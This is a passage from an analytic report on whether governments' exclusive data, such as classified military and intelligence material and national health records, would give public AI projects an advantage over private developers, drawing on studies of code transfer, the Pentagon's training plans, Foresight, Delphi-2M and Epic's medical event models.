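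Retrieval also costs less when facts change quickly. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million and points out that a model of moving markets soon needs retraining. It also describes a better use of training, which taught BloombergGPT to turn a plain request into Bloomberg's own query language and so fetch current figures from the company's database.

Retrieval can also help with skills, up to a point. Medprompt worked partly by finding solved questions similar to the new one. But no single document contains the pattern that links thousands of discharge notes to later readmissions, so a search cannot retrieve it. Retrieval also cannot help much with a retina scan if the model cannot interpret such images.

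If an archive is valuable mainly for its facts, a government has little reason to train a new model on it. Officials could connect the archive to a model they bought and learn things that outsiders don't know, but the model would be no more capable than the one its maker sells to others.

### Computer code, the main case of general transfer

The best evidence that training on one kind of data can improve a model in other fields comes from computer code. The idea began as a guess. According to *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), two researchers, Fu and Khot, noticed that later versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 were better at complex reasoning and suggested that training on code was partly responsible.

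*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared models trained with and without code. Adding code improved scores on most reasoning tasks, including questions on law and science that involve no programming. A model with 2.6 billion weights trained with code did better on these tasks than a text-only model with 13 billion.

When the total amount of training is fixed, adding code means removing prose, and either change could affect the scores. To separate the two effects, *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* includes a design that keeps the amount of prose constant while increasing the amount of code. A government that wanted to measure the effect of its archives would likewise need to keep the rest of the training data constant while adding them.

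*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, shows how large the transfer to a neighbouring field can be. The researchers continued training one model in several ways, with 400 billion tokens of code, 150 billion tokens of mathematics, or both. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and MATH is a set of competition problems. In the last two columns, the model could also write and run short Python programs.

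| Further training (per cent correct) | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K with Python | MATH with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Code | 5.9 | 3.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Mathematics | 20.5 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 9.4 |
| Code and mathematics together | 17.6 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 13.5 |

Training on code alone doubled the score on word problems, though from a very low start. Adding a first stage of code training also raised the final MATH score from 13.1 to 15.3. Some of that gain may simply come from the extra 400 billion tokens. Training on mathematics added about 10 points on MATH with less than half as many tokens. Training on code therefore improved the model's mathematics, but in this experiment training on mathematics itself worked much better, even though mathematics is about as close to programming as any subject gets.

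Researchers have several explanations for why code would help. A program spells out steps that people leave unsaid in prose. Its structure is strict, so a variable defined at the top of a file must keep its meaning 200 lines later, and a model that loses track of it will predict the next token badly. A computer can also run the program to see whether it works. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists logical consistency, compositional structure and lower ambiguity as the usual explanations, and says the field still lacks a systematic account of which aspects of code matter. *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (2024) stresses precision and checkability, since a model can write its reasoning as a program and a computer can catch some of the errors.

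### Does any state-held data resemble code?

Government-held data includes a large amount of software written by national laboratories and government departments, some of it for simulations that they keep secret. But private developers already train on the enormous public supply of code, and the government's code would mostly be similar.

Tax returns have a strict structure in which each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, and a wrong total is easy to detect. But those rules are public, so any developer can write a program that fills in millions of correct returns. Real files also contain the mistakes people make and inspectors' reasons for challenging them, which would teach a model about tax.

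Investigation files are a better candidate for improving a model in general. An auditor or a safety inspector often records each step from the first suspicion to a finding, and later events or an appeal may show whether the finding was right. Intelligence assessments also argue from evidence to a conclusion, though many of their conclusions are never clearly confirmed or refuted. A model might learn from such files how to keep a long inquiry organised, which would be useful in many other jobs.

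Exclusive data may not give a public project much of a lead in general capability. Examples of reasoning that is useful in many fields usually appear in many fields, and many of those examples will be public. Material found only in a closed archive is more likely to be specific to the work of the agency that created it. Long case files could be an exception, because people seldom publish every step of a two-year investigation. This is a conjecture, but a public project could test it cheaply by training two small models, one with the files and one without.

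### Adding new data without losing old abilities

A specialised archive can also make a model worse. During continued pretraining, the program adjusts the weights to predict the new text. If it sees only medical notes, nothing stops it from overwriting whatever the model used for translation or programming. Researchers call this forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix some of the old training data back in, so that the program lowers a weighted average of two losses:

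L = (1 − m) × L_old + m × L_new

Here m is the share of new data in the mixture. At m = 1, nothing in training penalises the model for forgetting what it already knew, and at a very small m it learns the new material slowly. For MedGemma, Google set the medical share at 2 per cent when it retrained the part of the model that processes images, and at about 12 per cent when it continued pretraining the language model. The team then reduced the weight of any medical collection the model started to memorise, and doubled the weight of any collection on which it was still improving at the end of a run. Clinical notes made up about 11 per cent of the text that NYU Langone assembled for Lang1.

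Mixing new material with a model's original training data increases the amount of training needed to use an archive. If new material makes up 12 per cent of the mixture, each new token requires about seven old ones. The scanned pages of the US National Archives contain under 200 billion tokens, so a single pass through them would require a training run of up to 1.7 trillion tokens. The developer also needs access to the original data. Google had Gemma's original training mixture, but a government that adapts another developer's model may have to use a substitute.

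Training a model for one task can also make it worse at another in the same field. *KMed-31B Technical Report* cites an experiment in which training on graded health conversations raised a model's HealthBench Hard score from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered its score on the MedXpertQA exam from 22.4 to 17.6. In another experiment, training the Swiss public model Apertus on invented patient cases improved its open-ended answers but lowered its MedQA score by 1.3 points. NAVER avoided the problem by training separate specialist models for different kinds of task. A single student model then attempted all the tasks, and the specialist for each kind graded its answers token by token.

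### Losing to the next general model

A specialised model keeps the limits of the base model it started from, and general models improve quickly. The Chinese medical model Baichuan-M2 was built from Qwen2.5 32B, a general model. In tests by Warner and colleagues, its win rate on checkable tasks was 0.552, compared with 0.500 for its base. Qwen3 30B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored 0.559 with no medical specialisation. Both newer models reason before they answer and Qwen2.5 does not, which accounts for part of each gain. Baichuan-M2 still beat Qwen3 30B on open-ended tasks, by 0.476 to 0.413. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Two medical models beat their own bases by about 17 and 20 per cent, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the best average of all the models compared.

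A developer that still has the data can use it to train a newer base model. NAVER applied its recipe to a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, and both of that model's HealthBench scores also rose. An archive can therefore stay useful after a model trained on it is replaced, as long as its owner is willing to pay for the training each time.

The data's owner ends up ahead in its field if the data improves its base model by more than that model trails the best general model. On retina photographs, medical training added 55 points to Gemma 3, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was only about 7 points better than Gemma 3, so MedGemma won easily. On MedQA, the training added 11 points but the gap was 19, so MedGemma lost. A public project with a weak base model could still lead in reading images that nobody else has, but in subjects with plenty of public text, it would need a base model close to the frontier to take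 the lead with its archives.

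## What would classified intelligence and military data add?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies hold images and recordings that private developers cannot get, and a great deal of written analysis. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train versions of their models on such material. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much this would improve the models, so the case for an edge depends mostly on what models could learn from the data.

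### What the secret data could teach

Intercepted calls and messages are the clearest example of secret data that the web lacks. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a 2025 investigation with the Guardian and Local Call, describes a language model built by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. According to one source, the unit trained it on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance of Palestinians. At one or two tokens per word, that is around 1 per cent of the first Apertus model's training text. The officer who presented himself as the project's leader said that existing models could handle the standard Arabic of books and news but not the spoken dialects. People rarely publish transcripts of their phone calls, so even a conversation about meeting outside a school was useful for training.

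Unit 8200 was still training the model in late 2024, and no test results are public. General models have improved since then, so the gap in dialects may have narrowed. A researcher at Human Rights Watch objected that the unit was using highly personal conversations of people not suspected of any crime. Surveillance law would restrict similar projects in many countries.

Satellite and drone images could teach a model to read a kind of picture it has rarely seen, as retina photographs did for MedGemma. Companies also sell satellite images, so what only the government has is the sharpest images, images from unusual sensors and, above all, the labels. For example, a model learns little from a blurred shape under a net unless an analyst has labeled it as a missile launcher.

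To learn expert reasoning from analysts' reports, a model would probably need the evidence behind them too. A finished report on its own looks much like the think-tank papers already on the web.

Operational logs record what units did, what they used and what broke. Training on them could help a model predict equipment failures or plan supplies, but most entries are short and repetitive, so they would add little else to a language model's abilities.

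Nuclear weapons laboratories hold designs, simulations and measurements from explosive tests, which the United States stopped in 1992. Scientists can check simulations against these measurements, and no private company can repeat the tests. Much of the data is numerical, though, and suits specialised scientific models better than chatbots. The laboratories also have technical documents. In Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, the leader of one of their AI projects says that commercial language models often do poorly on the laboratories' questions because they have never had access to this data.

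### The Pentagon's training plan

Under the plan, a company would put a copy of its model in a data centre accredited for classified projects and train it there on classified data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with the right clearance. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that officials wanted to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

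Companies' models were already answering questions about classified documents, but they had not been trained on them. The Decoder describes the plan as the first known sign that language model makers might train their models directly on classified data. The plan may not have been entirely new, since the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in 2025 that the agency was starting to train leading industry models on its own reports. The director did not say whether those reports were classified.

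A US defence official expected training on classified data to make models more accurate and effective "in certain tasks", according to a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that one such task is giving more detailed answers about situations that resemble past events the public never heard about. Neither account gives a test or target for judging success.

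The plan would produce a model that is only partly public. The government would supply the secret data, but a private company would supply the weights and all the general ability that came with them. The trained copy might beat the company's ordinary model at military work, but probably not at anything else.

### What the Pentagon has deployed since

The companies' work for the Pentagon began well before the plan. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts from July 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Prototypes built under these contracts became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. In August 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees US nuclear weapons, announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer on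 a classified network that its three weapons laboratories share. NNSA (2025) describes researchers using the models for problems such as how plutonium ages, but does not mention training the models.

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added special versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for more than 3 million military and civilian staff, which already offered Google's Gemini. In September the trade publication DefenseScoop called these models "military-tuned", but they are very unlikely to be the product of the March plan. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini are all approved for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A model that had learned secrets could not safely run on a platform that millions of people use for unclassified work.

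The tuning may affect the model's behaviour more than its knowledge. ChatGPT Mil is meant for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A contract document released through a freedom of information lawsuit included a request that OpenAI provide a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it seldom turns down a request. OpenAI told Biddle that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). The Pentagon also denies having agreed to it.

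Users' comments about the new models are anecdotal and concern features that have little to do with secret data. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that people using Palantir's Maven system on classified networks preferred the newer ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not run agents or connect to an inbox. Better tools would help this official more than a model with extra training.

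The weapons laboratories have come closer to training on closed data. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have used federated learning to build a prototype language model called Chandler without moving their datasets between sites. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated weights to the others. Software averages the three sets of weights, and each laboratory starts the next round from that average. An NNSA programme director told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need to train and keep retraining models on its classified datasets. The article contains no information on whether Chandler's data was classified, and no test scores.

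### Measured gains from public military text

The published measurements come from public military text. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on about 107 million tokens of US military doctrine and other government documents. They then trained it on 255,000 question-and-answer pairs based on doctrine and defence news, mixed with general examples, and trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. They tested it on questions from passages they kept out of training.

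| Model | Multiple choice (per cent correct) | Open questions (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| The same model after military training | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, no military training | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5, no military training | 92.2 | 72.3 |

The military training enabled the small model to outscore a general model nearly four times its size, but not GPT-5. Park and colleagues used GPT-5 to choose which test questions to keep, which may have slightly favoured GPT-5. The first stage, in which the model was trained on the documents' text, added little to the final result, as the model still scored 84.6 per cent on multiple choice without it.

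A vendor's experiment had a more favourable result. EdgeRunner AI, which sells models that run offline on military laptops, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) compared the trained model with GPT-5 on four military tests at three levels of reasoning effort. The trained model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven.

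Those ties are weak evidence that the two models are equally good. On the cyber operations test, which has only 142 questions, EdgeRunner's model made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, but the result counted as a tie because the difference was not statistically significant. On the largest test, with 5,000 questions, it made about 5 per cent fewer errors than GPT-5 at the same setting.

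Neither model improved on general tests. On the five general tests that Park and colleagues gave both the original and final model, the average score fell from 63.95 to 63.44. EdgeRunner's model showed no significant change from its base in 17 of 18 general comparisons and did worse in the other. A French project, *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), adapted a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to defence and reports comparable or better general performance.

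The main results of both SALUTE and EdgeRunner omit the most important comparison for the Pentagon's plan, between a specially trained model and a strong general model that can look up the same documents. Most of the questions are about what a manual or article says, so retrieval should help a lot. Training on secret data might produce a larger gain, because general models have never been trained on it but have probably been trained on much of the public doctrine. Retrieval would also help more, for the same reason. To show that training on secret data is worthwhile, the Pentagon would have to measure an improvement over a general model with access to the same files.

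### How secrecy limits training

A security clearance does not entitle someone to read every secret at that level. Agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments and admit only people who need it for their work. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, gives the example of an Iraq analyst, who does not need to read reports from secret agents about Chinese military technology.

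Training a model on data from several compartments breaks down the divisions between them. All the documents affect the same set of weights, and no one can reliably remove one compartment's influence when a user without access to it logs in. Because models can memorise and repeat parts of their training data, an agency would probably have to classify the whole model at the level of its most sensitive source. Aalok Mehta, who has worked on AI policy at Google and OpenAI, warned in comments reported by Engadget that if the whole department shared one model, people could get information from it that they had no clearance to see.

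The model might need more protection than any of its sources. Josh Wallin, of the Center for a New American Security, points out in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) that an adversary can work out a secret from several pieces of information that are each harmless alone. A model good at connecting documents would make this easier.

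Suppose an agency has 1,000 analysts and three compartments: 300 analysts can read reports from human sources, 200 can read intercepts and 150 can see images from a secret satellite. If access to each compartment is independent of the others, only 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 9 analysts can see all three. About 524 have access to at least one.

| Arrangement | Who could use it | Links between compartments |
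|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all three | 9 analysts | Learned in training |
| Three models, one for each compartment | 524, each using only the models they have access to | None learned in training |
| One general model with three locked libraries | 524, each searching only the libraries they have access to | Found at the time of the question, for analysts with access to more than one |

Access in a real agency would overlap more than this, since people on the same team tend to need the same material. But even with complete overlap, no more than 150 analysts could use the combined model. The agency could instead train a separate model for every combination of compartments, which would take seven models for three compartments and 1,023 for ten.

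The combined model's one real attraction is that it could learn from many cases which clues tend to belong together. For example, an intercept may mention a shipment, a satellite image may show the truck and a human source may name the buyer. The compartments prevent the pooling of data this requires. Federated learning lets each laboratory keep its documents, but it does not remove the problem, because the averaged weights still reflect all of them. Sandia Lab News reports that the researchers are still working on how to stop the model from memorising the data.

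Secrecy would also slow development. The few people with access to every compartment would have to do much of the testing, or the agency would have to admit more people and weaken the protection. Outside researchers could not look for faults. The government could not release the model, so schools, hospitals and businesses could not use it, and few outsiders could check a claim that it was ahead of private models.

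For now, secure systems usually rely on retrieval. German describes an analyst who asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches only documents the analyst is allowed to read, runs a commercial model on a secure server and often deletes the exchange afterwards. Ask Sage, one of the companies selling such systems, had 14,000 subscribed teams across 27 US government agencies by April 2026.

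Retrieval also makes it easier to change models. In 2026 the Pentagon disagreed with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that a federal judge ruled illegal in August. By September, according to Michael, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other companies' models. A new model can use an existing library of secret documents with little change. If the Pentagon had spent months training secrets into Claude's weights, it would have had to repeat that training on another model.

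### Lasting skills and perishable facts

Most secret facts lose their value with time, so retrieval suits them better than training. The number of warships in the Gulf may change before a training run finishes, and last year's troop positions are mostly of historical interest.

Some secret material may not be very distinctive either. Wallin thinks that in many cases most of the information is not especially sensitive, and Pentagon officials complain of frequent over-classification. A model can still learn from ordinary records if nothing similar is online, as with the Arabic phone calls. But much of the material is not ready to use. A notice for a new system describes outdated documentation, high error rates and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. If each page holds 400 tokens, as guessed earlier for the National Archives, the backlog would hold about 56 billion tokens, or about 0.2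 per cent of Behemoth's training set.

The case for training a model on this data is stronger when the data teaches a skill that changes slowly. How people speak a dialect, how metal and canvas differ on radar, and how plutonium ages will be much the same next year. A government could plausibly gain a substantial advantage in these areas, especially in interpreting images.

Analytic reasoning is the one skill a model could learn from these archives that might help with many other tasks. An agency could give a model the evidence that analysts had on a certain date, ask for a forecast, and score the forecast against what happened. But many of the outcomes, such as whether one country invaded another, are public, so private laboratories can run the same exercise using old news instead of the secret evidence that only the agency has.

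The outcomes can also mislead. If analysts warn of an attack and the army prevents it, the file shows a warning followed by no attack. Scoring by outcome alone would count this as a false alarm and train the model not to warn in similar cases. To avoid that, experts would have to review old cases and judge what would have happened if nobody had acted, and they would often disagree.

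## What would health records add?

Intelligence files often don't show clearly how a case turned out. Health records do so more often, because they record events with a definite answer, such as whether a patient had a stroke in the three years after a diagnosis. They also cover far more cases. Several teams have trained models directly on these records, including one inside England's National Health Service and one at an American software company.

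### From a patient's chart to a sequence

Hospitals and family doctors record diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and operations as codes. In date order, one patient's codes form something like a sentence, and a model can learn to continue it much as a language model continues text. Here is an invented patient:

| What happened | Tokens |
|---|---|
| A woman aged 54 enters the record | age 54; years 2020–2024 |
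| Her doctor diagnoses type 2 diabetes | office visit; type 2 diabetes |
| The doctor prescribes metformin | A10; BA; 02 |
| Half a year passes | six months |
| A laboratory measures her average blood sugar | HbA1c; band 24 of 30 |

This is a simplified version of the scheme used by Epic Systems, a US company whose software many hospitals use to keep patient records. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which has a vocabulary of 14,704 tokens. Splitting metformin's international code, A10BA02, into three parts lets the model use what it has learned about similar drugs, since every code beginning with A10 belongs to a diabetes drug. The latest version sorts test results into 30 bands, with narrow ones for extreme values. Epic's earlier model sorted them into ten equal groups, so a mildly raised result and a dangerous one could share a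 token.

Training works as it does for text, with medical events in place of words. To make a forecast, the model continues the record many times, choosing each event at random according to the probabilities it has predicted. If 12 of 100 simulated futures include a heart attack within three years, the estimated risk is 12 per cent. Random sampling gives that estimate a standard error of about 3 percentage points, or 6.5 points with only 25 futures. Rare events are harder to estimate, because an event with a risk of one in 1,000 would be missing from all 25 futures about 98 per cent of the time.

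### Foresight and its suspension

Researchers in London developed the first Foresight model from hospital records. Much of a record is free text, so they used software to pick out the medical concepts and trained the model to predict which would come next. *Foresight* (2022) reports that five clinicians tested it on simulated patients. This version was trained on data from 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital, according to a slide presentation of the same name by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson (2025).

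The team then trained a version on data from the whole of England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports more than 10 billion events, of over 40,000 types, from about 57 million people between November 2018 and December 2023. The researchers' own slides give the same number of people but about 8 billion events, while a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, *Foresight-SDE*, gives 51 million people and 13 billion events.

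The national model had 243 million weights. It used the design of Meta's Llama language models but started from random weights, so it had no earlier training on text. Training took four days on eight graphics processors inside NHS England's secure data environment. Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing but could not see the data or the model.

According to NHS England, the average person had about 175 events over five years. It calls the data "broad but shallow" and hopes to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans. The national version therefore added more than 55 million patients but does not include the notes that the first version learned from.

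Ellershaw and colleagues planned to test the model on events in 2023 and on the 30 days after a Covid infection, covering about 1,500 diseases. They would compare it with a simple statistical method that uses a patient's codes but ignores their order. No accuracy figures have been released, so nobody outside the environment can say whether the model beat the simple method. The campaign group medConfidential, a strong critic of the project, quotes the researchers' August 2026 preprint in *The Adolescent Health Study*. According to the quoted passage, the team had trained several versions and calculated some first scores when its access stopped, but had not yet asked to export them.

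The team lost access because some of the data came from family doctors' records that NHS England had collected for Covid research. Doctors' leaders said they had not known that anyone was using the records to train an AI model. On 29 May 2025, three weeks after the project's public launch, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator.

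NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it (Pulse, *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). It defended the work, saying that a data sharing agreement covered the research and that an advisory group of family doctors had reviewed the agreement (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025).

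According to medConfidential, the regulator found that legal responsibility for the data lay with NHS England and not with Health Data Research UK, the institute behind the research consortium, which removed the basis for the complaint. medConfidential disputes what the institute told the regulator. The project is still paused, and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says the team has not submitted it for approval.

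In February 2026 the government directed NHS England to share the same family doctor records for wider research. This applies to members of three large studies who have already consented, according to HDR UK's *Linking GP data for consenting research participants is gamechanger* (2026). It would not cover a model trained on the whole population.

### Delphi-2M, from Britain to Denmark

Delphi-2M, which predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history, used data from far fewer people and has published results. Its developers trained it on 0.4 million participants in UK Biobank, a research collection of volunteers' health data, then tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its weights. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* reports accuracy comparable to that of existing single-disease models, and meaningful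 estimates of disease burden up to 20 years ahead.

A model that predicts diseases together can account for death from one before another develops. Someone who dies of a heart attack at 60 cannot develop dementia at 80, but a model that predicts only dementia can easily leave this out. Delphi-2M simulates both risks within the same future health history.

The developers also found that the model had learned biases from its training data. UK Biobank recruited people in middle and early old age, so nobody who died young could have joined, and people who volunteer for medical research tend to be healthier than average. The Danish test shows that the model still works in another country, but it could rank patients usefully and still underestimate the risk for people unlike the volunteers.

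If records from 400,000 people are enough to match the specialised models, a national archive more than 100 times larger may add little for common diseases. The number of records matters more for rare diseases. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear in about four of Delphi-2M's training records and about 570 of Foresight's. A private database with 300 million patients would include about 3,000 cases.

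### Epic's models and their scaling results

Epic's private database, Cosmos, pools de-identified records from health systems that use Epic's software. In August 2025 it covered more than 300 million patients and 16.3 billion encounters in 310 health systems, according to *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025). Epic worked with researchers from Microsoft and Yale to train three models, named Comet, on the records of 118 million of those patients. The training data covered January 2012 to April 2025 and contained 115 billion events, or 151 billion tokens.

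That is about 975 events per patient, more than five times as many as Foresight had, over a period about two and a half times as long. Epic filtered its patients first, which may explain part of the difference. The private firm still had more people, more years and more detail on each person than the public project.

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks against smaller models they had trained separately for each task. The largest version, Comet-L, generally matched or beat the smaller models. It did better on most complications of diabetes. For patients with high blood pressure, it did better on five of ten tasks and tied on one. But for patients with high cholesterol, it did worse on every diagnosis, and the researchers do not know why.

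In one of those defeats, Comet-L reached an AUROC of 93 per cent when predicting chronic heart failure within a year, where guessing would score 50. A smaller model did better, so the high score partly reflects how easy the outcome is to predict. The smaller models were also trained on Cosmos. A health service could therefore get much of the predictive value of its records from simple methods.

Epic's scaling results are better evidence of how useful the records are as bulk training data. As with text, loss fell predictably as the models and training sets grew, and scores on medical tasks rose as loss fell. The table includes Epic's 2026 model, Curiosity-0826-4B.

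| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Computing (10²⁰ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet-S | 62 million | 90 billion | 1,450 | 0.67 |
| Comet-M | 119 million | 160 billion | 1,340 | 2.3 |
| Comet-L | 1 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1,700 | 140 |
| Curiosity-0826-4B, first stage | 4.3 billion | 320 billion | 74 | 114 |
| Curiosity-0826-4B, both stages | 4.3 billion | 756 billion | 176 | 312 |

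The first analysis put the best ratio at roughly 1,000 tokens for each weight, compared with about 20 for ordinary text. To reach that ratio, Epic trained Comet-L on the same records about 11 times over. When Nagarathnam and colleagues repeated the analysis for the new model, the best ratio dropped to about 75. They attribute the drop to better training settings and a program that shuffles the records more thoroughly. They had also changed the tokens, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable, but much of the first models' apparent need for data seems to have come from how Epic trained them.

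In the new curves, the best number of weights grows as C^0.52 and the best number of tokens as C^0.50, where C is the amount of computing. With ten times as much computing, the ideal model would have 3.3 times as many weights and train on 3.2 times as many tokens. The team fitted these curves to runs that used at most a thousandth as much computing as the final model's first stage, and checked them against one larger run.

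A single pass through the new training set is 320 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the text that Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth. At 75 tokens per weight, that suits a model with about 4.3 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model. At Comet's rate of 1.3 tokens per event, Foresight's 10 billion events come to 13 billion tokens, enough for about 175 million weights. Even a whole country's records would therefore add very little to the volume of a frontier model's training data.

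Curiosity-0826-4B generally matched or beat its predecessor, and its average error in predicting laboratory values was 18 to 46 per cent lower. It also covers children, and predicted new asthma diagnoses in them about as well as in adults, with an AUROC of 74 to 79 per cent. It predicted sickle cell crises less well in children (82 to 85 per cent) than in adults (91.5 per cent). The model also had more weights, more kinds of data and an input twice as long, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra records.

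Cost would not stop a public project from doing the same. All of the new model's training took about a twentieth of the computing that DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022, by the usual estimate (6 × parameters × training tokens).

### What a national service still has

Cosmos covers people who use hospitals and clinics with Epic's software. If a patient moves to a clinic with a different system, the record may stop. Epic's model represents the gap with tokens for passing time, which Nagarathnam and colleagues say do not indicate whether the patient was alive or still under observation. A national service with access to every hospital's records and the death register could tell a healthy patient from one who has left or died.

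Deaths are the clearest example. Hospitals consistently record deaths on their wards, but Cosmos can miss a death at home unless someone reports it later. The new model predicts recorded deaths with an AUROC of 82 to 94 per cent, but its training and testing use the same records. If a death is missing from them, the model is trained to predict survival, and the test counts that prediction as correct. Linking the records to a death register would fix both the training and the test.

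Birth records show a similar gap. Of the 49 million children in Epic's training and test population, only 14 million have a record of their birth. A national service that follows people from birth could connect events in infancy with illness in middle age, once it has kept usable digital records for long enough. England could offer much more than the five years of data that Foresight received. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has more than 25 years of records, but few of its patients were in its care as children.

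The state's lead is smaller in genetic and social data. Cosmos includes some genetic variants and some social information about patients. UK Biobank and Genomics England have much richer genetic data. The February 2026 directions will connect that data to family doctors' records, but only for participants who consented. Governments can also link health records to school, tax and benefit records, which no hospital software company has for a whole population. The planned Adolescent Health Study in the UK would link teenagers' answers on mental health to their school, health and tax records, according to medConfidential, which objects to the study's leadership and safeguards.

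Family doctors' records may be the most useful addition for England. In *SurvivEHR*, Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues trained a model on 7.6 billion coded events from 23 million UK primary care patients. That is about 330 events per patient, nearly twice Foresight's average, even though the data come only from family practice. These records capture early symptoms, repeat prescriptions and small changes in blood pressure, often long before a patient reaches hospital.

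### What the records get wrong

A medical record reflects a patient's health only indirectly, through what doctors did and wrote down. A doctor who orders a blood test for heart damage already suspects a heart attack, so the order is a clue even before the result arrives. A model can score well by using such clues. If the hospital starts giving the test to everyone with chest pain, the order stops being a useful clue, even though heart attacks haven't changed. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, argues that models must separate changes in the patient from the effects of how people observe and record them.

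Wrong dates can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a patient arrives with chest pain on Monday and doctors diagnose a heart attack on Wednesday, but the hospital's system files the diagnosis under the date of admission. Monday's record then already contains the diagnosis the model is being tested on. Another review, *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), describes a study called EHR2Trace, in which this kind of misdating substantially inflated measured performance. A model trained on the misdated records lost accuracy when it had only what doctors would have known at the time. Epic's new scheme guards against one form of the problem by recording separately when a laboratory took a sample and when it reported the result.

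Coding also differs between places. American hospitals bill by code, so they have a reason to record every condition that affects payment, while other countries pay in other ways. Laboratory results are also less uniform than they look, because Epic sorts them into bands separately for each unit of measurement and then drops the unit. If the hospitals that use one unit treat sicker patients, "band 24" could mean a more dangerous level at those hospitals than elsewhere.

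Some details are recorded poorly across an entire health system. medConfidential describes the NHS's ethnicity data as mostly terrible and says the preprint's list of sources omits the improved ethnicity dataset that NHS England built during the pandemic. Foresight's developers planned to compare accuracy across ethnic groups, and errors in the ethnicity labels would make that comparison unreliable.

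The most serious limit is that health records can make it hard to separate a treatment's effect from the reason doctors prescribed it, a problem statisticians call confounding. Doctors give blood thinners to people at high risk of stroke, so patients on these drugs may have more strokes than patients who don't take them. A model can correctly predict this difference. But if someone deletes the drug from a patient's record to see what would happen without it, the model may predict a lower risk of stroke, even though stopping the drug would raise it. The problem resembles that of the military warning that prevents an attack, because a successful treatment leaves a record of high risk with no stroke afterward.

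Adding more patients does not remove confounding, because the same prescribing habits shape every record. Foresight's developers list simulated trials among its possible uses, but such trials would need strong assumptions about why each patient got each treatment. RECOVERY, the British trial that found dexamethasone saved lives in severe Covid, avoided this problem by assigning treatments at random. A health service that runs many trials and links them to its records might have more valuable data than one with records alone.

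The models can still be useful for prediction. Delphi-2M worked in Denmark, and NYU Langone's Lang1 kept its advantage at another health system. But a model can rank patients correctly and still overestimate every patient's risk when it is used at a new hospital with healthier patients. Nagarathnam and colleagues want further tests for this problem at each site, as well as tests on different patient groups and in new settings.

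### Is there any gain outside medicine?

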